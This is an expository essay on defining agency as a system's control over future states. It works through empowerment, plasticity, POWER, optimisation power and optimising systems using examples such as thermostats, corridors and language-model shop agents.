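# Agency as control over future states, and how long-horizon consistency is measured in AI systems

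## What it means to define agency by control over the future

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has this capacity. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists disagree about how much of the world the word covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts with the widest sense, in which anything that changes something else acts on it, so acid is an agent when it eats through a pipe. In a much narrower sense, only a being with intentions has agency.

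Another family of definitions, between these two, treats agency as a system's capacity to determine through its actions which future states come about. This is close to ordinary usage, which *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) gives as the ability to take actions or affect outcomes. Computer scientists have included the future in their definitions since at least 1996, when Franklin and Graesser wrote that an agent acts on its environment "so as to effect what it senses in the future" (quoted in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, 2025).

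*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives a more exact test. A system has agency if it can behave in at least two ways that lead to measurably different futures outside it, at a chosen distance in time. For example, someone who throws a stone leaves the world measurably different from how it would otherwise have been. The test does not consider goals or beliefs. Tsiokos has applied it only to a tiny simulated world and claims nothing from it about real organisms.

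A definition of agency as control over the future should determine which systems are agents, how much agency they have, and over what span of time. A system can have a lot of agency over the next minute and none over the next year, a difference that a yes-or-no answer would not capture.

How much of the future a system could determine is a separate question from how much it does determine. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) give the example of the best player at a poker table, who may lose to bad luck but would probably have won with other cards. They locate the capacity for agency inside the system, so a brain keeps its agency even if the body cannot carry out its intentions. By contrast, a short definition on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, allows that a child whom nobody lets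 act freely lacks agency for external reasons. A definition based on control must agree with LessWrong's on this point, because what a system can determine depends on its surroundings as much as on itself, and even a very capable agent has no control in an environment that ignores its every action. Feeling in control does not establish that someone has control either, since a person's power to affect the world can shrink while the experience of agency stays intact, according to *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023).

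Control over the future also varies in how far ahead it reaches. *Agency from a causal perspective* asks why governments can pursue large infrastructure projects over decades while early language agents such as AutoGPT veered off course quickly. Part of the answer is long-horizon consistency, which means keeping the goal, the picture of the situation and the commitments intact throughout a long task and across repeated runs.

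### Four cases

To count as an agent, a system must have an effect on the future that varies with something it could do differently. An asteroid on course for Earth may change the future more than any person ever has, but it can only follow its path. Tsiokos includes systems with a single available action as a check on the method, and they score zero at every horizon. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, exclude such systems from the start by requiring at least two possible actions and two possible observations. Other accounts reach the same conclusion without calculating a score. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) grants that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed but denies that it is an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, contrast a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to anchor,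 with a grain of sand in a current, even where the two move in similar patterns. One reader commenting on the essay *Decomposing Agency* tests every proposed definition by asking whether it would make a black hole an agent.

A thermostat is a harder case. Its two actions, turning the heater on and turning it off, depend on what its sensor registers and affect the temperature an hour later. Abel, Bowling and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its observations influence its actions and its actions influence its observations. A working thermostat seems to meet both conditions.

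*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) excludes the thermostat because it defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions began to affect the world differently. If the heater were replaced with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But designers who knew of the swap would have built the thermostat to work the other way round, so the thermostat and the process that created it do count as an agent when taken together. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, also considers a system's history, arguing that agency requires control and that a system has to acquire control by learning. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) reserves "agency" for systems that can alter their own control rule while running, and calls a device with a fixed rule merely autonomous. Even the classification that Kagan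 and colleagues built to settle such cases is inconsistent. It lists on/off thermostats among memoryless systems, but lists "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch fully on or off, among systems with an internal state.

If agency is defined as control over the future, a thermostat is an agent, though a very minimal one. This is less of a problem for the definition than it may seem, because the definition treats agency as a matter of degree.

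Whether the thermostat counts as an agent may also depend on who is asking. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any verdict on a system's agency presupposes choices about where its boundary runs, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees, the paper notes, fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees". Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This objection is weaker than it seems, because velocity also depends on a frame, and there is still a fact about how fast a train is going once the frame is fixed. Anyone judging a system's agency should therefore state what is inside the system, which outcomes matter and how far ahead they are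 considering.

The third case is a person with severe amnesia, who talks, reasons and acts sensibly from moment to moment but keeps no new memories for more than a few minutes. She can decide whether the kettle goes on, but it is much less clear whether she can make a dinner party happen next week. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state that keeps track of it. In her case, that state may have to be kept in a diary or a friend's memory.

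The fourth is a language model running a shop. It orders stock, sets prices and answers messages from suppliers, and it should still have money after months of simulated trading. Each decision may be easy on its own, but an order placed on day 90 has to fit what the agent promised on day 60. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) cites one such test, Vending-Bench, as a benchmark of long-term coherence, but argues that benchmarks of this kind still provide no framework for measuring agency separately from intelligence.

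### Reasons and predictions instead of control

Two better-known accounts sort these cases differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson hold that an action is something a being does intentionally under at least one description, and that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which combines a goal with a view about how to reach it. If someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still her action, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". On this account the asteroid and the thermostat are not agents, but the person with amnesia is, since she puts the kettle on because she wants tea. Daniel Dennett considers it appropriate to ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so yields good predictions. The thermostat therefore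 qualifies to the extent that "it wants the room at 20 degrees" helps anyone predict its behavior, while mechanics predicts the asteroid's path better. A definition by control requires neither reasons nor predictability, so if the burglar runs, the person who turned on the light determined that future whether or not she intended it.

Defining agency by control over the future counts unintended influence as much as deliberate influence. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two by testing whether a system would adapt if its actions had different consequences, since only a system that would adapt can be trying to bring those consequences about. They also show how an account based only on observed behaviour can fail. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as if its goal were to stop the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

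### States, actions and bits

Measuring control requires a few terms. A *state* is the situation at one moment. For the thermostat, it is the room's temperature, the weather and the heater's setting. An *action* is one of the system's possible outputs. An *observation* is the information the system receives about the state, such as a temperature reading to the nearest degree, which leaves out most of the state.

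A *policy* is a rule that maps observations to actions. Räz writes it in the usual form, P(a|s), the probability of action a when the system has just received input s. Abel, Bowling and colleagues let the action depend on the whole history of actions and observations. In practice, a system can use only the part of that history that is stored in it or its surroundings.

The *horizon* is how far ahead one looks. In small models, researchers count it in steps of one action each. For language-model agents, they may also count it in tokens (the word fragments that such models process), simulated days, or the time a person would take to do the same work.

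*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If an outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. *Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. For an action A and a later state S, it is I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A), where H(S|A) is the uncertainty about S that remains when one knows A.

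Suppose a lamp has an unreliable switch. "Up" should turn the lamp on and "down" should turn it off, but 10% of the time the lamp does the opposite. Knowing which way the switch was pressed therefore always leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. How much uncertainty this knowledge removes depends on how the person uses the switch.

| Share of presses that are "up" | Uncertainty about the lamp | Uncertainty left after learning the press | Mutual information |
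|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0.68 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

No other pattern of pressing beats the even split. The *channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any pattern of inputs can achieve, so a switch that works 90% of the time transmits at most 0.53 bits per press. The loss is 0.47 bits rather than 0.1 because nobody can tell which presses went wrong. If the bulb turned red at each failure, the capacity would be 0.9 bits.

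The capacity describes what the person could do with the switch, while the row for her actual habits describes what she does with it. Researchers have built measures on this difference. Empowerment measures the range of futures within reach. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) defines it as the channel capacity from a sequence of actions to a later observation. Optimisation power instead measures how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one a system reached.

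The table's top row is zero because mutual information measures how far outcomes vary with actions, and someone who always presses "up" never varies her action. She still keeps the lamp lit nine times out of ten, and in the everyday sense she is responsible for the light. Mutual information therefore does not capture a steady influence that holds the world in one state.

The measure can also overstate control. Tsiokos constructs a case in which an outside schedule drives the outcome, much as a timer drives a street lamp. The calculation yields 1 bit of control if the schedule is counted as the system's own choice, but the correct result is 0 because the schedule is part of the surroundings. Counting the many conceivable paths of an asteroid as options open to it is the same mistake.

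A chain of switches shows why the horizon matters. Suppose the lamp operates a second, equally unreliable switch, which operates a third, and so on, with each switch taking one step. The first press can transmit 0.53 bits to the state after one step, 0.32 after two, 0.20 after three and less than 0.01 after ten. The influence fades because nothing in the chain corrects errors.

### Language-model agents

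A language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of a given text. By itself, it changes nothing outside the conversation. It becomes part of an agent when other software turns its text into actions; *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) lists tool calls, environment queries and code execution. A *language-model agent* is a model that runs in a loop, where software acts on its output and returns the result as text. In the shop, the model writes an order, and the software sends it to the supplier and adds the reply to the model's next input.

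*Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) describes the loop in terms of policies. An agent consists of a language model, the context it receives and the tools available to it. At each step t, the system draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal G, the tools T and the context from the previous step, C_{t−1}: a_t ~ π(· | G, T, C_{t−1}). The shop's history is not in the formula, so it can affect the next action only through the context or through something a tool can fetch.

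A *context window* is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one step, and months of invoices and emails may not fit into it. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that manages the loop, the tools, the notes and the context, so it determines much of what the model has to work with on day 90. Anyone drawing the agent's boundary has to decide and state whether the scaffold is part of the agent or part of its surroundings.

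*Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) contends that language-model agents struggle to satisfy any of the usual criteria of agency, although they appear to meet many of them. The systems have changed a good deal since then, but they differ from the other three cases in that their behaviour may adapt without any change to their weights, the numbers fixed by training. Kenton and colleagues deny agency to most trained reinforcement-learning policies because a frozen policy cannot adapt when its actions start to have different effects. A language-model agent's weights also usually stay the same throughout a run, but if someone writes into its context that the heater now cools the room, its next action may change.

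## Control as the range of futures an agent can bring about

One way to measure how much of the future a system can determine is to count the futures it can choose between. Counting its actions would not work, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different days. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, dealt with both problems by treating an agent's actions as a message that travels through the world to the agent's own sensors. The more of the message gets through, the more control the agent has. They called this quantity *empowerment*:

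E_n = max I(A_1, …, A_n ; O_n), with the maximum over all distributions p(a_1, …, a_n)

Here n is the horizon in steps, A_1, …, A_n is the sequence of actions, and O_n is what the agent observes after the last one. I is the mutual information, in bits, between the action sequence and that observation, and p(a_1, …, a_n) is the probability that the agent uses each sequence. Empowerment is a channel capacity because it is the maximum of this mutual information over all choices of p.

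Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), describes two ways an agent can have zero empowerment. Regardless of what the agent does, its observations either stay the same or change at random.

Only effects that return to the agent's sensors count toward its empowerment. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but Klyubin and colleagues leave this out of the patient's empowerment if she never perceives any result. By the same rule, someone who writes a will has no empowerment over what happens to her house after her death. This restriction doesn't fit a definition based on future states of the world well, but it is easy to remove, because Klyubin and colleagues allow any variable that the actions affect to replace the final observation.

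Their own experiment shows how much the sensor matters. A simulated agent on a grid had four steps to move, and its sensor gave a rough bearing to a signal source, with 16 possible readings. An evolutionary search looked for the sets of moves that gave the most empowerment. Near the source it found sets that gave 4 bits, the most that 16 readings can carry. Twenty cells away it found only 2.81 bits, because four short moves could not change the bearing much. With longer jumps, the agent had 4 bits at all six places tested.

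### A walk along a corridor

Suppose an agent stands on an endless line of cells. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, every move succeeds, and it always sees which cell it is in. After n steps it can be in its starting cell or any of the n cells on either side, which makes 2n + 1 possible cells. The sequence of moves determines the final cell, so the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the final cell, which is highest when the agent reaches every possible cell equally often. Empowerment is therefore log₂(2n + 1), or 1.58 bits for one step and 4.39 bits for ten.

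The 59,049 different sequences of ten moves lead to only 21 cells. "Left, then right" ends in the same place as "stay, then stay", so the measure does not count the two as separate futures. Once the horizon n is large, doubling it adds only about one bit of empowerment.

If walls enclose the agent in five cells, it can end up in at most five places, so its empowerment cannot exceed log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, however many steps it takes. The number of steps it needs to reach this limit depends on where it starts.

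| Steps | Starting in the middle cell | Starting in an end cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 2.32 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 or more | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

Klyubin found the same pattern in a ten-by-ten maze, which Capdepuy reproduces. Empowerment is high in cells with short routes to many others and low in dead ends.

The limit of 2.32 bits holds only because we count just the final observation. If we count every observation, two routes to the same cell are two different futures. An agent starting in the middle of the corridor has nine distinct routes of two steps, or 3.17 bits, and 28,821 distinct routes of ten steps, or 14.8 bits. So anyone measuring an agent's control over the next ten steps has to specify whether "the future" means the final state or the whole path.

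An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows. Capdepuy considers a corridor of three cells in which the agent is equally likely to start at either end. If it knows which end, it has 1 bit of empowerment over the next step. If it does not, it has only 0.58 bits, because each move only rules out one of the three cells. Moving left, for example, leads to the left end or the middle, depending on where it started.

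### Agents that react to what they see

The 2005 definition covers only plans that an agent settles before its first step, so it understates the control of any agent that adjusts its actions to what it observes along the way.

Suppose a lamp on a staircase is on whenever the upstairs and downstairs switches are in different positions. Somebody has set the upstairs switch at random, and a woman downstairs sets the other. (Capdepuy makes the point with an XOR gate, a circuit that works the same way.) If she cannot see the upstairs switch, she has 0 bits of control over the lamp, since either position of her switch lights it half the time. If she knows how the upstairs switch is set, she has 1 bit. Now suppose she has two steps, and can look at the upstairs switch before setting her own. Any sequence of actions fixed in advance still gives her 0 bits, although she can turn the lamp on or off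 as she likes by choosing her switch's position after she looks.

Taking the maximum over policies, which let the agent react, does not fix the problem if the measure is still mutual information, because mutual information is the same in both directions. Someone who watches a series of coin tosses and writes each one down produces a record that shares almost a bit per toss with what she sees, but she has no influence on the coin.

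Capdepuy therefore uses *directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990:

I(A_1:n → O_1:n) = Σ I(A_1:i ; O_i | O_1:i−1), summed over i = 1, …, n

The notation A_1:i means the actions from step 1 to step i. Each term measures how much information the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations gave. For the woman writing down coin tosses, every term is zero, because her record gives no information about the next toss. For the woman on the stairs, the second term is 1 bit, because once she has seen the upstairs switch, her choice determines what the lamp does. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any available policy achieves. If the agent does not react to its observations, directed information and mutual information are equal.

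Capdepuy set out this version for completeness and did not test it. The rest of his thesis uses either a one-step horizon or agents without feedback.

### Plasticity

An agent's observations can also influence its actions. Abel and colleagues call the extent of this influence *plasticity* and measure it with the same formula in the opposite direction, as the directed information from observations to actions. An agent has zero plasticity if it always acts in the same way, follows a timetable, or bases its actions only on its own earlier actions. An agent can be plastic without being random. For example, a device that copies each observation into its next action has as much plasticity as possible in a world with enough variety, even though its actions are completely predictable from its observations.

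Their main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. This follows from their definitions. An agent is a function that takes the history of actions and observations and returns probabilities for the next action, and an environment is a function that takes the same history and returns probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns one definition into the other, so the influence of observations on actions is both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment. If two people play poker, each is the other's environment. The player with more chips has more bets to choose from and thus more empowerment, which gives her opponent more to react to.

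Massey and Massey showed in 2005 that the mutual information between two whole sequences equals the sum of the directed information in each direction. In the coin example, all the directed information runs from the coin to the record. Abel and colleagues extend this conservation law to any two stretches of time, such as actions on days 1 to 10 and observations on days 80 to 90.

This extension can understate control over distant outcomes because it counts only what earlier observations have not already revealed. Suppose a shopkeeper orders a hundred chairs on day 1, sees them arrive on day 11 and never sells one. On day 80 the chairs are still there because of her order, but nothing about them is new to her, so the formula puts her influence on days 80 to 90 at zero. The 2005 measure avoids this problem because it uses the final observation without subtracting what came before.

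The conservation law implies that, over n steps, empowerment and plasticity together cannot exceed n times log₂ of the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. The agent in the five-cell corridor has three moves, so its limit over ten steps is 15.8 bits.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse learns as much as it can but controls nothing. In the rightmost room, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse has nothing to learn from it. The rooms in between allow some control and some learning.

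They conclude that designers of agents have to balance the two quantities, but the theorem only rules out both reaching their maximum over the same stretch of time. Repairing a thermostat's jammed sensor and disconnected heater, for example, raises both its plasticity and its empowerment. An agent can also alternate between periods of learning and periods of control.

### Is a system with both quantities an agent?

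In these terms, Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent when its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This test is appealingly simple, and it excludes a timetable, which has no plasticity, and a spectator, who has no empowerment. It also has two serious problems.

The first problem is that, by the mirror result, whenever a system counts as an agent under this test, its environment does too. If a thermostat has empowerment and plasticity above zero, so does the house it heats, because the house's empowerment is the thermostat's plasticity and the house's plasticity is the thermostat's empowerment. It may be acceptable to count both of two poker players as agents, but hardly to count a house as one. Distinguishing the thermostat from the house requires a criterion that the test leaves out, such as having a goal or being able to adapt.

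The second problem is determinism. Abel and colleagues point out that every agent has zero plasticity in an environment where its actions fully determine its observations. The five-cell corridor is such an environment, so an agent that watches its position and turns round at each wall has no plasticity there and, by this test, is not an agent. The mirror result is that a system whose observations fully determine its actions has zero empowerment, if we consider only the policy it actually follows. This excludes an ordinary thermostat, which seemed to pass on a looser reading.

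Both systems can count as agents again if one considers alternative environments or policies. Abel and colleagues define plasticity as a maximum over a set of environments, so the agent in the corridor has some plasticity if the set includes corridors where moves sometimes fail. The thermostat has empowerment if other policies for the same heater count. Abel and colleagues also suggest measuring how much observations change an agent's memory or beliefs. An agent that can remember only five observations may be uncertain even in a deterministic world at step seven, because it has forgotten how it got there. With any of these changes, however, whether a system counts as an agent depends on which alternatives one allows, and the test does not specify them.

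### Choice, effect and traceable outcomes

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, set stricter conditions. Their central quantity is *bi-predictability*, the share of all the information in an interaction that its two sides have in common:

P = I(S, A ; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

S is the information the agent uses to act, A is its action, and S′ is the state that follows. P cannot exceed one half outside quantum physics. Forward uncertainty, H(S′ | S, A), can also be compared with backward uncertainty, H(S, A | S′). The first is the uncertainty that remains about S′ when S and A are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains about S and A when S′ is known.

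On their account, a system has agency if its state does not fully fix its action, if its action affects the next state beyond what the current state predicts, and if forward and backward uncertainty differ. Intelligent action also requires both uncertainties to be low, which lets the agent control the outcome and lets an observer trace the outcome back to what the agent did.

In a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, Hafez and colleagues measured a P of about 0.48 and almost no difference between the two uncertainties. In a simulated running robot that had learned by trial and error, P was 0.33 and backward uncertainty was clearly the larger of the two. They also disturbed the robot in 168 trials, for instance by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. An alarm that combined P with the two uncertainties and their difference detected 89% of the disturbances, compared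 with 44% for an alarm based on the robot's reward. The comparison is uneven because the first alarm used four signals and the second used one, but the result suggests that an agent's control over its surroundings can weaken before the change shows in its reward.

The conditions give odd results as a definition of agency. The first requires some randomness, so a chess program that always plays the move it rates best has no choice and does not qualify, but one that tosses a coin between two moves may. The third requires the two uncertainties to differ. Suppose an agent always starts from the same cell on the open line and picks each of its three moves equally often. Its move determines the next cell, and the next cell reveals its move, so both uncertainties are zero. The agent fails the test because its control is perfect and fully traceable. If it starts from a random cell of the five-cell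 corridor instead, an observer who sees only the outcome can no longer tell where it came from. Backward uncertainty rises to 1.58 bits and the agent passes, although it has no more control over its next cell than before. Traceability may be desirable in an agent, especially one that others have to work with, but the difference between the two uncertainties is a poor sign of agency.

### Weighting futures by goals

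Empowerment treats all distinguishable futures alike. A measure called POWER, which Alexander Turner and colleagues defined in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), asks how useful the available futures would be for many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Each goal R assigns a reward to every state. V*_R(s) is the total reward that the best policy for that goal would collect from state s onward, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step of delay. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. E_R is the average over a chosen distribution of goals, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

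In the five-cell corridor, suppose each goal gives every cell a random reward between 0 and 1. A very patient agent, with γ close to 1, walks to the best cell and stays there. The best of five such rewards is 5/6 on average, so the agent's POWER is about 0.83 wherever it starts. For a very impatient agent, only the next cell matters. Its POWER is 0.75 if it starts in an inner cell, where it has three options, and 0.67 if it starts at an end, where it has two.

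So far POWER ranks positions much as empowerment does. But an object that can never leave its cell has zero empowerment and still has a POWER of 0.5, the average reward for standing still. A system can therefore have substantial POWER without any control, because POWER includes the reward it would receive even with no options. A more useful measure of agency is how far its POWER exceeds that of a system with no options in the same place.

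### Could do and does

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, as Klyubin and colleagues accept. One objection is that agency should depend on what the agent actually does. Capdepuy describes an agent that follows rising empowerment through a maze to a central spot and then stops, keeping its options open indefinitely without using any of them.

One reply is that measuring only what an agent does has a worse fault, since it gives a score of zero to the person who always presses the lamp's switch "up". Her empowerment does not fall, because it also covers the presses she could have made. The same formula can also measure actual influence. Abel and colleagues do this by restricting the set of policies to the one the agent follows, and some work on language-model agents uses a version of this called effective empowerment.

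The word "could" is still ambiguous, because an agent may be physically able to do something without knowing how. Suppose someone can turn the dial of a safe with a million possible combinations but has never learned the right one. If the calculation uses the true combination, she has 1 bit of empowerment over whether the safe opens. If it averages over all the combinations she cannot tell apart, she has 0 bits, which is surely the better answer. Likewise, a woman with severe amnesia may have the same physical abilities and kitchen equipment as her neighbour, so a maximum over all conceivable policies gives both the same empowerment over next week's dinner. The maximum should cover only policies that the agent could carry out with its knowledge, memory and computing power. Abel and colleagues allow for such limits and note that they reduce empowerment.

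### Trivial differences

A more damaging objection is that empowerment counts trivial differences between futures as much as important ones. Someone who can type any ten letters into a private note has 47 bits of empowerment over the note, while a head of state who can decide whether a war begins has 1 bit over the war. Klyubin and colleagues give milder examples. If an animal in a dark cave can produce a flash that it sees, the flash adds to its empowerment even if it is useless. Turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as two different results if the agent can feel which hand moved, but as the same result if only the visible page counts.

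The page also shows how to answer the objection. Whoever applies the measure decides which outcomes to distinguish, and can record only "war" or "peace" and ignore the note. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule of energy and describes the resulting figures as "benchmark-relative rather than universal". It calls for comparisons to state how finely outcomes are distinguished, the amount of noise and the length of the horizon. On these terms, comparing 47 bits over a note with 1 bit over a war is a mistake, because the two figures distinguish outcomes at different levels of detail.

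A longer horizon removes some trivial differences between futures without anyone having to choose which ones matter, because effects like ripples on a pond soon die out. Other trivial differences persist, and a scratch on a rock may outlast a government. The scratch doesn't affect POWER if none of the goals in its distribution depends on it, but someone has to choose those goals. Empowerment can be used to compare how much control two agents have over the same outcomes, or how much one agent has before and after it loses a tool, but not to determine which outcomes are worth controlling.

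## Control as steering towards a target, and systems that steer without being agents

Empowerment measures how many futures an agent can choose between, but not whether it gets the one it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of success instead. It ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then asks how likely it was, with nothing steering, that the outcome would be at least as good as the one the agent reached. The smaller this probability, the greater the agent's optimisation power, in bits:

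optimisation power = log₂ (1 / P(an outcome at least as good as the one reached))

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent reaches the fourth best. Four outcomes in 1,024, or one in 256, are at least this good, so its optimisation power is 8 bits. The best outcome would have given 10 bits and the worst 0. The measure depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, so the fourth best gives 8 bits even if it is far worse than the third.

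### What would have happened otherwise

The calculation needs a baseline, which is the probability of each outcome without steering. Yudkowsky says that one can count the outcomes if there are finitely many, but he also describes the measure as how surprising the result would be without an optimisation process. These two baselines can give very different answers. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room within half a degree of 20 °C, and temperatures closer to 20 °C rank higher.

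| Baseline | Chance of being within half a degree of 20 °C | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Every temperature from 0 to 40 °C is equally likely | 1 in 40 | 5.3 bits |
| January, heater always off | 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits |
| January, heater always on | 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits |
| May, heater always off | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |

"The room without the thermostat" could describe two baselines, because the heater could stay either on or off. Choosing a baseline is even harder when the system is a person. If a shopkeeper had never existed, her shop might have stood empty, or someone else might have run it almost as well. Measured against the second baseline, a competent shopkeeper has little optimisation power, although she makes every decision.

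People also apply their own baselines. Yudkowsky suggests that those who saw no progress in AI were ignoring any solution that comes easily to humans, however hard it would be for a chimpanzee. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) asks whether optimisation could be measured on one consistent scale, as information is. Bits of optimisation power do not yet provide such a scale, because two figures are comparable only if they use the same baseline.

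### Luck, effort and invented goals

The measure scores outcomes, so it counts luck as optimisation. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of a million to one scores about 20 bits despite having no control over the draw. Yudkowsky's alternative scores the plan by how few of the possible plans have an expected result at least as good. All lottery tickets have the same expected value, so picking the winning one scores 0 bits. However, this version requires knowing each plan's likely outcomes and how much better one outcome is than another.

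Commenters on the post objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts. A burglar who opens a lock by trying all 1,024 combinations scores 10 bits, the same as an owner who knows the right one. Another reader found it odd that climbing a single hill could score as high as finding the tallest of many hills. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which he was not trying to measure. Someone else asked how the measure differed from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. These objections matter if optimisation power is supposed to measure intelligence, but much less if it is supposed to measure control, because the burglar can open the door just as the owner can, and money is one of the main ways people influence the future.

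The need for a goal causes more trouble, because every outcome is the best one for some set of preferences. If 30 coin tosses give a random-looking sequence, a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky therefore accepts a supposed goal only if it helps with prediction. Describing the goal and the mind's power must shorten the whole description of what happens, and there must be no simpler description that does as well. For example, there is no need to say that a coin which always lands heads wants to. Goals become useful when we cannot predict a system's steps but can predict where they will lead. Yudkowsky concedes that this depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human as we predict a machine.

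### Returning to a target after a disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that moves from any of a wide set of starting states, called its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. This definition uses neither the baseline nor the preferences. It concerns how robustly the system reaches the target states, whereas Yudkowsky considers how improbable the result is.

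One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates √2 by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to bring its square closer to 2. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and reaches the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result. With the code he prints, any positive guess up to 15 leads to √2, but a guess of −1 leads to −√2, and with a guess of 30 the numbers grow without limit, so Flint's claim that any first guess will do is not quite right. The program's basin of attraction, the set of guesses that lead to √2, is limited, as Flint says such basins are in physical systems.

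A team of builders with materials and a blueprint is also an optimising system, because if someone knocks down a wall at night, the team rebuilds it the next day. The balls on a billiard table are not an optimising system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

Flint always considers the builders and the bricks together, so he does not have to decide beforehand what is steering and what is being steered. Some systems can't be divided this way. A tree grows towards its full size and sprouts again if someone cuts it down, but no part of it optimises the rest. Its DNA can't be singled out as the optimiser, because every cell has a copy and a copy does nothing without the cell around it.

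AI researcher Daniel Filan raised two puzzles for earlier definitions, and Flint uses this approach to answer both. The first is that a bottle cap keeps water molecules in a tiny share of the places they could be, so some definitions make it an optimiser. Flint excludes it because the water only stays where it is, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. The second is whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since the person could not earn any without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together are an optimising system, and that looking for the part responsible makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

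Flint describes optimising systems in three ways. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large. *Duality* is how clearly it divides into a part that steers and a part that is steered. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change could give it a new target. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom unless a barrier stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so adding the robot makes the system more robust. It also adds a new weakness, because changing a few bits in the robot's memory could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. He suggests that retargetable systems may be close to what people mean by agents.

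His definition can also include a time horizon. Every optimising system eventually runs down, so he considers requiring a system to tend towards its target only up to some time T.

Kenton and colleagues point out that Flint does not say which part of an optimising system is the agent. Retargetability does not identify the agent, because changing almost any part of a system will change where the system ends up. Flint is not trying to identify an agent, but anyone who defines agency as control over the future has to say who or what has that control.

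### Would it act differently?

Kenton and colleagues identify agents by experiment, testing whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A thermostat on its own fails this test. In one of their examples, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse goes right because that gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese, compared with 30% if it goes left.

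A clockwork mouse that always turns right would behave the same way as a real mouse that goes right to get cheese. To distinguish the two, the experimenters change the consequences of turning. If they usually put the cheese on the left, a real mouse that learns this will start going left. If they keep the cheese mostly on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, it should also go left. The clockwork mouse keeps turning right in both cases.

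The experimenters can also test what the mouse wants by making cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. In another test, they make the mouse's choice have no effect. If the mouse still adjusts to where the cheese is, it is not doing so for the sake of the consequences.

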